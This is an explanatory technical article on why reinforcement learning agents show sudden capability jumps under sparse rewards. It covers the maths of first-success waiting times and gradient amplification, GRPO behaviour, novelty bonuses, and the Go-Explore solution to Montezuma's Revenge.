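# Sparse-reward exploration breakthroughs as a source of sudden capability in reinforcement learning

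## What is a sparse-reward problem, and what counts as a sudden jump?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, control simulated robots and, more recently, solve problems in mathematics and programming. When reward comes often, performance tends to improve gradually. But on some tasks, the program earns reward only for a behaviour that it almost never produces by accident. Performance can then stay near zero for a long time and, once the program has succeeded a few times, rise to near perfect in a small part of the training run.

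The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The rule by which it chooses actions is its *policy*. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish: one game, one run at a robot's chore or, for a language model, one sampled answer. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected total reward over an episode,

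E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ],

where r₀ is the reward at the first step and rₙ the reward at the last.

That formula doesn't specify which actions are right. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, each training example is labeled with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, stress that a reinforcement learner has no such labels and must find the rewarding actions by trying them. This creates a trade-off between *exploitation*, repeating what has worked, and *exploration*, trying actions whose results are unknown. A simple compromise in Murphy's survey is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability. This works well enough when the next improvement is an action or two away from what the agent already does, but badly when it is a hundred precise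 actions away.

### Sparse and deceptive rewards

A reward is *sparse* when the agent receives it only after a long or rare sequence of correct actions, with no feedback before then. In Murphy's notation, the reward is zero for almost all combinations of situation and action. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) discusses tasks that require hundreds of precise actions or more between rewards. Its example is a robot searching a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few and far apart, so a robot rewarded only for finding one gets no feedback during nearly all of its search.

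The same robot illustrates a worse problem. To protect it from damage, its designers might subtract points whenever it hits something. Early in training, the robot is much more likely to hit something than to find someone. Exploring therefore loses points, so the robot may learn to stay put, which loses none. Such a reward is *deceptive*, meaning that it leads the agent away from the behaviour that would score best overall. In the Atari game Pitfall, 32 positive rewards are scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions bring small penalties. Ecoffet and colleagues report that standard algorithms learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

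An obvious remedy for sparse rewards is to reward partial progress, but this often introduces deception. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. A reward for reaching the machine is sparse. A reward for reducing the straight-line distance to it gives constant feedback, but may steer the robot into a dead end or teach it to knock over furniture on the way. Designers can end up choosing between too little guidance and bad guidance. In another task from the same paper, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for a completed placement. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames of training.

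How sparse a reward is depends on the grading as well as the task. If a program must pass twenty tests and the grader gives 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise, the reward is sparse for a weak programmer. The same task has a much denser reward if the grader gives the fraction of tests passed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models rely on all-or-nothing rewards.

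Sparsity also depends on the policy. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that random play in that Atari game finds about one reward every half a million steps. A policy that had already learned to imitate human players would find rewards far more often. A policy's *prior* is the set of tendencies it brings to reinforcement learning from earlier training, and its *starting success rate* is the probability that one attempt succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. Calling a task "sparse" without specifying the policy and the grading rule leaves out much of what determines its difficulty.

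### Three curves on which a jump can appear

People who talk about a sudden jump in AI may be looking at quite different plots.

The *training curve* plots one network's score against training time within a single run. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model on a family of programming puzzles. It solved fewer than 1% of them for about 450 steps of all-or-nothing reward, then abruptly improved to solving nearly all of them.

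The *scaling curve* shows ability against model size, or against the computation spent on training. Each point is a separate, fully trained model, so the curve does not show any one model improving. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such curves. On a test of simple arithmetic, successively larger versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one of a network's adjustable numbers). The points on these curves can lie far apart. On a test of word meanings, Google's PaLM model did markedly better with 540 billion parameters than with 62 billion, but the larger version took about ten times the computation. Those two points alone cannot show whether the ability would appear gradually or all at once at the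 sizes in between.

The *record curve* shows the best published result over time. Ecoffet and colleagues drew one for Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which algorithms made slow progress for years. Each point may come from a different research group, using different algorithms, amounts of computing power and sometimes rules. In 2018, Salimans and Chen complained that there was no standard way to evaluate agents on the game in their setting, because each method added a different amount of randomness to the play. Such differences can account for part of a jump on a record curve.

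A hypothetical task shows how weakly the curves are related. A lock has two buttons and opens after one particular sequence of ten presses. Each attempt is ten presses and earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. An agent that presses at random opens the lock on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. A laboratory trains an agent and records the first success after about a thousand attempts. Training then makes those ten presses more probable, and further successes follow. By the five-thousandth attempt the agent opens the lock 95% of the time, so the training curve has a jump.

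The laboratory then repeats the experiment with networks of five sizes. Ten presses are easy to store, so all five networks finish at about 95%, and the scaling curve is flat. Suppose also that other laboratories had published agents with success rates of 85%, 90% and 93% over the previous three years. Each of those agents went through a period without reward and then a steep rise in success, but the record curve shows only their final success rates, so the new result raises it by just two percentage points.

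With a longer lock, the pattern can reverse. If the sequence has forty presses, random pressing opens the lock about once in a trillion attempts. Suppose no agent succeeds for years, and then a laboratory trains a policy to imitate recordings of people who know the sequence. The policy starts at a 30% success rate, and reinforcement learning raises it smoothly to 95%. The record curve jumps from 0% to 95% with one publication, although no run contained a jump. If only the largest of five networks can hold forty presses in memory, the scaling curve also has a step, even if that network learned steadily.

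So we can't infer a jump on one curve from a jump on another without knowing more, especially how long the run took and what other systems could already do. The curves can cover very different lengths of time. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained agents that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, and each run took nine days on one graphics processor. On a record curve plotted over years, each run would be a single point, regardless of how its score changed during training.

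### Three measures of success

The vertical axis causes as much confusion as the horizontal one. Saying that an agent "can" do something may mean that it has done it once, does it regularly, or has a high average score.

Claims to be first usually rest on whether a success has ever occurred. Hafner and colleagues counted the share of their trained agents that found at least one diamond in the course of training, and all of them did within 100 million steps. This is a reasonable way to measure exploration, but the answer depends on how many attempts the agent gets. For language models the usual form of the measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single problem, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines the expected value as the probability of at least one correct answer among k samples. If each attempt succeeds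 independently with probability p, that is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem that a model solves on 5% of attempts. The model is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. In eight attempts, a typical number during training, it has about a two-in-three chance of failing every time. An observer who saw only those eight attempts would often conclude that the model could not solve the problem.

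The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, which for language models is called pass@1. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports a Minecraft agent that collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe, a harder item, in 2.5%. A later agent, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), reached diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes. The two agents trained under different conditions, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The headline "AI collects diamonds in Minecraft" would be true of both, but it leaves out how often each one succeeded.

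Average score is the least direct of the measures, because it mixes frequent small gains with rare large ones. The 2019 version of Go-Explore averaged 666,474 points on Montezuma's Revenge with some hand-coded knowledge of the game, while its best run passed 18 million. Averaging across runs can also hide jumps. Researchers normally repeat a run with several *seeds*, the random starting points that distinguish otherwise identical runs. If ten runs each jump at a different time, their average rises gradually even though each run rose suddenly.

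These measures can move separately even within one run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter language model on problems with checkable answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training first discovers new ways of reasoning and then sharpens them. That may be right, but 1,024 attempts, like eight, can miss rare successes. A correct answer that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about one in ten samples of 1,024. The early rise in pass@1024 could therefore come from very rare successes becoming more common, without any new ways of reasoning.

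### Two kinds of jump

A *discovery-driven jump* is a fast rise in performance that follows an agent's first successes at a rare rewarded behaviour. Salimans and Chen describe the loop behind it, in which random actions happen to lead to reward, training reinforces them, and the agent becomes more likely to take them again. If a run's records show that successes were already common long before the rise, something else caused it, and it is not a discovery-driven jump. The jump appears on the training curve, and whether it also appears on the other curves depends on circumstances like those of the lock.

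*Scale-driven emergence* is the appearance of an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones trained in the same way. The jump appears when performance is plotted against model size. This definition is close to that of Wei and colleagues, who add that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. That condition is better left out of the definition because critics argue that the suddenness may come from the choice of metric, a case summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

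Published work uses these terms more loosely. Tang and colleagues call behaviours "emergent" when they appear during a reinforcement learning run, and Sun and colleagues call their jump "grokking", a term for abrupt improvement late in training. One ability can also meet both definitions. A larger network may start with a higher success rate, and so reach its first success in a run where a smaller network never does. The ability is then missing from small models and present in large ones, but the large one still acquired it through discovery.

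Cases like that leave open whether discovery and emergence are different mechanisms or one mechanism plotted against two different axes. Discovery-driven jumps also raise a question about *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Forecasters call takeoff discontinuous if it includes a leap far above the earlier trend. Takeoff happens over calendar time, while discovery-driven jumps happen within training runs, so showing that these jumps make an abrupt takeoff more likely requires a separate argument.

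## Why does learning stay flat and then rise quickly?

A flat stretch on a training curve can have two causes. The agent may not have succeeded yet, so training has nothing to reinforce. Or it may already succeed occasionally, but each success raises the success rate too little to show on a plot. Simple models can be used to calculate both delays.

### Waiting for the first success

If the two-button lock needs a sequence of N choices instead of ten, random pressing opens it with probability p = (1/2)ᴺ, so the first success takes 1/p = 2ᴺ attempts on average. Each additional choice doubles this average, which reaches about a million attempts at 20 choices.

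The waiting time follows a geometric distribution, so the first success comes on attempt t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹p. With 20 choices, one run in ten succeeds within about 110,000 attempts, and one in ten still has no success after 2.4 million. Two laboratories running the same experiment could easily see their jumps at very different times by luck. The wait is also memoryless. After a million failures, the expected remaining wait is still about a million attempts, because the agent has learned nothing from the failures.

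Now suppose, for simplicity, that the agent repeats the winning sequence on every attempt after its first success. Each run's curve is then a single step from 0% to 100%. But the average over many seeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ,

which for the 20-choice lock reaches 38% after half a million attempts, 61% after a million and 85% after two million. The average has no flat period at all. It is steepest at the very start and bends over from there. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, accordingly recommend looking for plateaus in individual runs.

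### Better exploration can shorten the wait

The doubling with each choice is partly a property of random play. A better exploration strategy can reduce the number of attempts, by an amount that depends on what the agent observes. If the lock gives no sign of progress, even an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about half of 2ᴺ attempts on average. An agent that can see how far it has got can need far fewer.

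*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a problem called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right. A chest in the bottom-right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of -1, and only an agent that moves right every time can open it. Each move right along the diagonal also carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The action that means "right" varies from cell to cell, so the agent has to learn it separately in each one.

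Random play reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ, as in the lock. At N = 50 the expected wait is over a quadrillion episodes. An agent that only maximises its expected reward never reaches the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out in expectation and the moves carry a penalty. If the agent also takes some random actions, the expected wait is still on the order of 2ᴺ episodes.

An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise. It moves right wherever it knows how, so in each episode it learns the correct action in at least one more cell on the diagonal. It therefore solves the problem within N episodes, so N = 50 takes at most 50 episodes instead of a quadrillion. Osband and colleagues call this *deep exploration*, meaning that the agent takes several steps that bring no reward or new information in order to reach a place where it can learn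 something.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of optimism, because the agent in this example knows the layout of the grid and where the chest is. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that optimistic methods are hard to compute in large problems. They propose a randomised alternative in which the agent draws a new plausible guess about the rewards before each episode and acts on it. In Deep Sea, this method takes at most about twice as long as optimism.

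Random exploration can also fail when an agent has enough capacity to represent the solution. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes a chain of states in which agents exploring by random perturbation need exponentially many episodes, even though a few features are enough to represent the solution. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of diagnostic tests for agents, includes Deep Sea at sizes from 10 to 50, with 10,000 episodes at each size. At N = 20, random play has about a 1% chance of reaching the chest in that many episodes, while the learning time of an agent that explored deeply grew steadily with size up to N = 50.

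How long an agent waits for its first success therefore depends on both the task and the exploration method. Go-Explore similarly shortens the search by keeping an archive of places it has already reached. A prior learned from human play, like that of the Minecraft agent VPT, shortens it by raising p before reinforcement learning begins.

### Slow amplification after the first success

The lock calculation assumed that one success was enough. Ordinary training is much slower than that. Take a policy with two actions, A and B, which earns 1 for A and 0 for B. The policy is a *softmax*, the standard formula for turning a network's numerical preferences into probabilities. With two actions only the difference in preference, z, matters, and the probability of choosing A is

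p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The expected reward is simply p. Gradient ascent, the basic training method, changes z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, which is dp/dz = p(1 − p). With learning rate c,

dz/dt = c p(1 − p).

To get the change in p itself, we multiply by the same slope again:

dp/dt = c p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, its growth rate is therefore proportional to p squared. One factor of p arises because the agent rarely takes action A and so rarely reinforces it. The other arises because, under a softmax, a given change in preference barely changes the probability when that probability is low.

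Integrating the equation from p = 0.001 to p = 0.9 shows that the agent spends about 97% of the total time below p = 0.1, and nearly half of the total time going from 0.001 to 0.002.

In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, a success adds c(1 − p) to z and a failure changes nothing. With c = 0.1, each early success multiplies the odds of A by about 1.1, so the agent needs about seven successes to double its success rate. The first doubling takes around 5,000 attempts. The equation predicts that the agent will spend about 10,000 attempts below a 10% success rate, and then only about 270 going from 10% to 90%.

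In this example, the first success arrives after 1,000 attempts on average, so waiting for it accounts for about a tenth of the flat period and amplification for the rest. If the learning rate were ten times higher, the first success would nearly triple the odds of success, and waiting would account for most of the flat period. The two causes look the same on a plot of average reward, but a record of individual successes distinguishes them.

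A lock with many choices behaves similarly. If qᵢ is the probability of getting the i-th press right and each press has its own preference, the same derivation gives dp/dt = c p² Σ(1 − qᵢ)², where p, the probability of the whole sequence, is still squared. The flat stretch doesn't require discrete actions either. In a model from *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026), training has to move a continuous parameter towards a target. With dense reward, the learner climbs a quadratic function that gets steeper further from its peak. Sparse reward instead contributes a bell curve around the target, which is almost level far away.

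Raising the learning rate to remove the plateau risks making performance collapse. Suk and Duan (2025) prove in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* that this happens when the step size exceeds a threshold, which depends on the success rate and response length. A step size that is safe at one stage of training may therefore be too large at another.

### Natural gradients and the cost of attempts

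A different update rule removes much of the amplification delay. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, instead of how much it changes the underlying parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that, for a softmax, this gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which an action spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the average. With two actions and a reward of 1 for A, that is

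dp/dt = c p(1 − p),

the equation of ordinary logistic growth. The logarithm of the odds now rises at a constant speed, and the agent spends only about half of its time below 10%.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the difference in a setting with no waiting, because the learner sees what every action would have earned. The learner has to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the softmax learner had almost stopped choosing tails, and it adapted slowly even though it could see that tails was now winning. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, the softmax learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation,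 stayed constant.

Theory suggests that the problem can be much worse in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of situations, with at most three actions in each, where the ordinary softmax gradient takes more than exponentially long in the effective length of the task. The learner has exact gradients and starts with a uniform policy, so neither sampling luck nor a bad start explains the delay. The time needed to learn each main link of the chain is at least roughly the time needed two links earlier, raised to the power of 1.5. Natural gradients avoid this slowdown. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so this worst-case result can't be used to estimate how long typical tasks take.

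Natural gradients don't remove the wait for successes, though. The smooth equations use the average effect of the learner's actions, which in practice the learner has to estimate from attempts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) corrects for this by counting each unit of training time as about 1/p attempts when successes are rare. The logistic growth rate then becomes p²(1 − p) per attempt, and the flat stretch returns.

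| Update rule | Growth of p, up to a constant | Share of time below 10%, on the way from 0.1% to 90% | Effect of starting at one in a million instead of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax gradient | p²(1 − p)² | 97% | about 970 times as long |
| GRPO, acting on softmax preferences | (p(1 − p))^(3/2) | 84% | about 29 times as long |
| Natural gradient | p(1 − p) | 52% | about 1.8 times as long |
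| Natural gradient, with time counted in attempts | p²(1 − p) | 99% | about 990 times as long |

The second row follows from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which models GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at one problem. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. This enlarges the updates when successes are rare and lowers the exponent from 2 to 3/2. Heckel and colleagues find that GRPO has hardly any slow start when time is measured in updates, because their model lets training adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Real networks fit neither model exactly, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

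### When every attempt in a group fails

Both models of GRPO assume that the group contains some successes and some failures. If all attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO* that the same happens when all attempts succeed.

The model gets more feedback as its success rate rises. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ, which is the problem's pass@G. Suppose each training step uses 48 groups of 16 attempts, all on problems that the model solves once in a million tries. A group is useful if it contains a success, and the chance of that is about 16 in a million, so there would be about one useful group every 1,300 steps. At p = 0.001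 there would be about three every four steps, and at p = 0.05 more than half of the 48 groups in each step would be useful on average.

When a success does appear, GRPO weights it heavily. By the formulas in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, a lone success among 16 attempts receives a weight of about +3.9, and each failure receives −0.26. But rescaling of this kind can't help when every attempt in a group fails.

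One alternative is to learn from failures by penalising every attempt in an all-fail group. Heckel and colleagues tested rules that do this on arithmetic puzzles that a three-billion-parameter model initially solved about 2.5% of the time. After training, the model solved about 80% with their rules, compared with 74% with GRPO. When they modified one of the rules to ignore all-fail groups, it did worse, though still better than GRPO, so the failures carried some useful signal. But in a second experiment, the model started at 1.3% on school mathematics problems, and most groups had no success. Those groups would have dominated the updates, so Heckel and colleagues switched the penalty off for the first 50 to 100 steps. Penalising a wrong answer shifts probability to everything else the model might write, nearly all of which is also wrong. On models that already solved 30–40% of their problems,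 the choice of rule made no noticeable difference.

Another approach is to make early successes more common. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put worked examples in front of half of the training problems at the start and gradually phased them out. On programming problems in Q, a specialised language used in finance, ordinary GRPO raised the share of problems a model solved from 0% to 5%. Training with temporary examples raised it to 26%, even though the final test included no examples. This fits the idea that a shortage of successes was holding training back, although the examples also taught the model something directly. With a different training algorithm, the method helped on three reasoning tasks and hurt on two.

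### How much one attempt can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass/fail reward can reveal. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001 and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. An agent that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from failing again.

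Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *bits per sample*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where each labelled answer is worth −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.001 that is about 10 bits, almost 900 times as much as a reinforcement learning attempt provides. In Patel's example, a model continuing the phrase "The sky is" is given the next word, "blue", in supervised training, but has to guess it from a vocabulary of around 100,000 words and word fragments in reinforcement learning. Patel adds that, if each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, most of the computation is spent at success rates where attempts reveal very little.

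A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) before it receives a single pass or fail, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). It therefore gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token, compared with Ord's estimate of about 3 bits for most of ordinary language-model training. Ord notes that both figures are upper limits on learning, and that grading partial success would raise the limit for reinforcement learning.

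*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often improves language models noticeably in as few as ten steps, which seems impossible if it provides so little information. The essay speculates that the few bits it does provide are enough because each one concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. This seems a plausible explanation for the fast rise. The flat period still fits this account because, according to the essay, a model must first reach a non-trivial success rate by other means.

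The ceiling also can't explain slow amplification. In the 20-choice lock, the first success reveals all 20 bits of the combination, so an agent that stored the sequence could open the lock every time from then on. If a gradient-trained policy needs dozens more successes, the reason is how its update rule uses that information.

### Plateaus from interference between skills

Some plateaus appear after the agent has already learned part of a task. Schaul and colleagues trace one kind to competition between skills that share parameters. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with action 1 right in the first situation and action 2 right in the second. The policy has separate parameters for each situation, plus one shared parameter that favours the same action in both situations. Improving the policy in one situation therefore tends to make it worse in the other.

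If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two situations, the first changes according to

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

The first term is the growth law for a single softmax choice, up to a constant, and the second is the interference. Suppose the agent succeeds 5% of the time in the first situation and 20% in the second. The interference then outweighs the growth, and J₁ falls while J₂ rises. Once the agent has mastered the second situation, J₂(1 − J₂) approaches zero and the interference disappears. But J₁ must now grow from an even lower level, where growth is slowest. Overall performance plateaus at about half of its maximum, then rises again.

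Schaul and colleagues find that this requires both interference and a policy that generates its own training data. The severe plateaus largely went away when they gave each situation separate parameters, collected data with random actions, or replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training. A supervised learner gets a useful correction even in situations where it always fails, so its updates don't shrink along with its success rate. In larger versions with eight competing skills, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

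These results come from very small problems with deliberately conflicting skills. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that games with many rooms or levels, including Montezuma's Revenge, may have the same structure. They also stress that many complex tasks show no visible plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill often helps with another. A jump after such a plateau counts as discovery-driven only if successes at the suppressed skill had become rare, since otherwise interference alone caused the delay.

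### Where the simple models fail

The wait is memoryless only if p stays constant until the first success. This is roughly true if the agent trains on one task and receives no reward. Usually, though, something else changes the policy before then. A deceptive reward, like the penalty for moving right in Deep Sea, can lengthen the wait. Training on other tasks can raise or lower p.

The growth equations also describe an average learner, while a real one updates on a limited sample. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) corrects for this in small policies by adding random diffusion to the replicator equation, so that individual runs scatter around the smooth path. When successes are very rare, the path is hardly smooth. According to Patel, a batch provides almost no information unless it contains a correct answer, in which case the gradient spikes.

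Finding the reward may not end the plateau when the learner is a neural network. The two-action model has a single parameter, and every success moves it in the right direction. A network also has to form internal representations of its situation, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that learning can stall early if successful attempts produce only weak gradients in the directions needed to form them.

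Taken literally, the equations imply that a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues describe this as a limit on reinforcement learning for language models. They say such training can amplify existing solutions but cannot create ones to which the model assigns zero probability. A softmax never assigns exactly zero, but a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is zero for practical purposes. However, the argument is weakened by treating each problem separately, because training a network with shared parameters on one problem changes its success rate on others.

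That sharing can greatly shorten the wait. Suppose a model must get all L steps of a problem right. In the setting that *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses, the reward above the level of guessing is roughly proportional to the model's skill at a single step raised to the power L. With 20 steps, raising that skill from 0.5 to 0.8 increases this factor from about one in a million to about 1%, and raising the skill to 0.95 increases the factor to 36%. A model that practises the same steps on shorter problems, where rewards are common, can therefore learn to solve the long ones without having to find a complete solution by chance.

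## How was Montezuma's Revenge solved?

In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull, fetch a key worth 100 points and carry it back up to a door worth 300. The player loses a life after a single mistimed jump. The game has only three distinct levels, and every later level is nearly identical to the third.

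Ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress on the game. DQN, an early algorithm that learned to play many other Atari games well, scored 0. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported that ordinary algorithms usually failed to leave the first room. According to the 2019 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, the best of them reached about 2,500 points, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience. At the game's 60 frames per second, that is more than eleven years of continuous play. An average human player scores 4,753.

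Random play in Montezuma's Revenge so rarely earns a reward that training had almost nothing to reinforce, and later rewards lay hundreds of precise steps further on. UCT, a standard planning algorithm, could try out moves in the game's emulator before choosing one, but it still scored 0 because the rewards were too far ahead for it to find.

### Rewarding novelty

The first real progress came from giving the agent a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching situations it has seldom seen. At each step the agent learns from e + i, where e is the game's own reward and i is the bonus. The agent then gets feedback for entering a new room even if the room contains no points.

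In a small environment, a program can count how many times the agent has been in each situation. If the count is N, a typical bonus is proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Counting fails on Atari games because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. Even the thousandth view of the first room can have a count of zero if the skull is in a slightly different place.

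Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a statistical model that assigns each screen a probability, based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be a screen's probability just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same screen just afterwards. If the model were a simple tally of N visits out of n, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives

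N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Because the model gives similar screens similar probabilities, a familiar room stays familiar when the skull moves. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for an entirely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and about 0.005 after a hundred.

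With this bonus, a version of DQN learned to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The average was much lower, at 3,705 in the comparison by Ecoffet and colleagues, so the random seed still made a large difference.

Another way to measure novelty is by prediction error, since a neural network predicts familiar things better than unfamiliar ones. But an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the static and the bonus never runs out. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by changing what the network has to predict. A *target* network, with random parameters that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to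 reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has seen, and its error is the bonus. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game no longer make the task unpredictable.

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They also picked up keys and opened doors, because doors lead to new rooms. In the best setting, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at some stage. The bonus alone could therefore lead agents to rewards that ordinary methods very rarely find.

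With both rewards, the best agent often found 22 rooms. Burda and colleagues believed their method was the first to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state. It averaged 11,347 points, but only one run in ten finished the first level. On Pitfall, it scored slightly below zero.

### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why novelty bonuses stalled. The first is *detachment*, in which an agent loses track of places worth exploring. An agent uses up a novelty bonus by collecting it. Suppose an agent starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. By then, training has overwritten much of what the agent had learned about the west maze. The path to the unexplored half is already familiar, so it carries too little bonus to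 draw the agent back.

*Derailment* occurs when an agent's exploratory actions stop it from returning to a promising place. Suppose a ledge lies 200 precise actions from the start, and the agent acts randomly 5% of the time. If every random action ruins the attempt, the agent reaches the ledge about once in 29,000 attempts, even if it has learned the route perfectly. Cutting the randomness to 1% raises its success rate to 13%, but the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

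The best evidence for derailment comes from the simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. In their 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues trained the arm with a count-based novelty bonus and examined 20 runs. In every run, the arm touched the object and closed both sides of its gripper around it at least once. But in 18 of the runs, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, although grasping often carried some of the largest bonuses. The agent had found the grasp and had an incentive to repeat it, but could not do so reliably. The case for detachment rests more on argument, mainly the example of the two mazes.

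### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore replaces the bonus with a memory of places. Its first phase, the *exploration phase*, uses no neural network in the main version. The program groups similar screens into *cells* and keeps an *archive* with one entry for each cell. An entry holds a saved state of the emulator, the actions that led there and the score so far. The archive starts with only the opening of the game, and the program then repeats four steps:

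1. Choose a cell at random, favouring those it has seen less often. In the 2021 version without game-specific features, a cell's weight is 1/√(C + 1), where C counts the earlier exploration steps that passed through it.
2. Return to that cell by loading the saved state.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the explorer keeps moving in one direction.
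4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

The archive prevents detachment because every cell in it always has some chance of being selected. Loading the saved state prevents derailment because the program doesn't explore on the way back to a cell.

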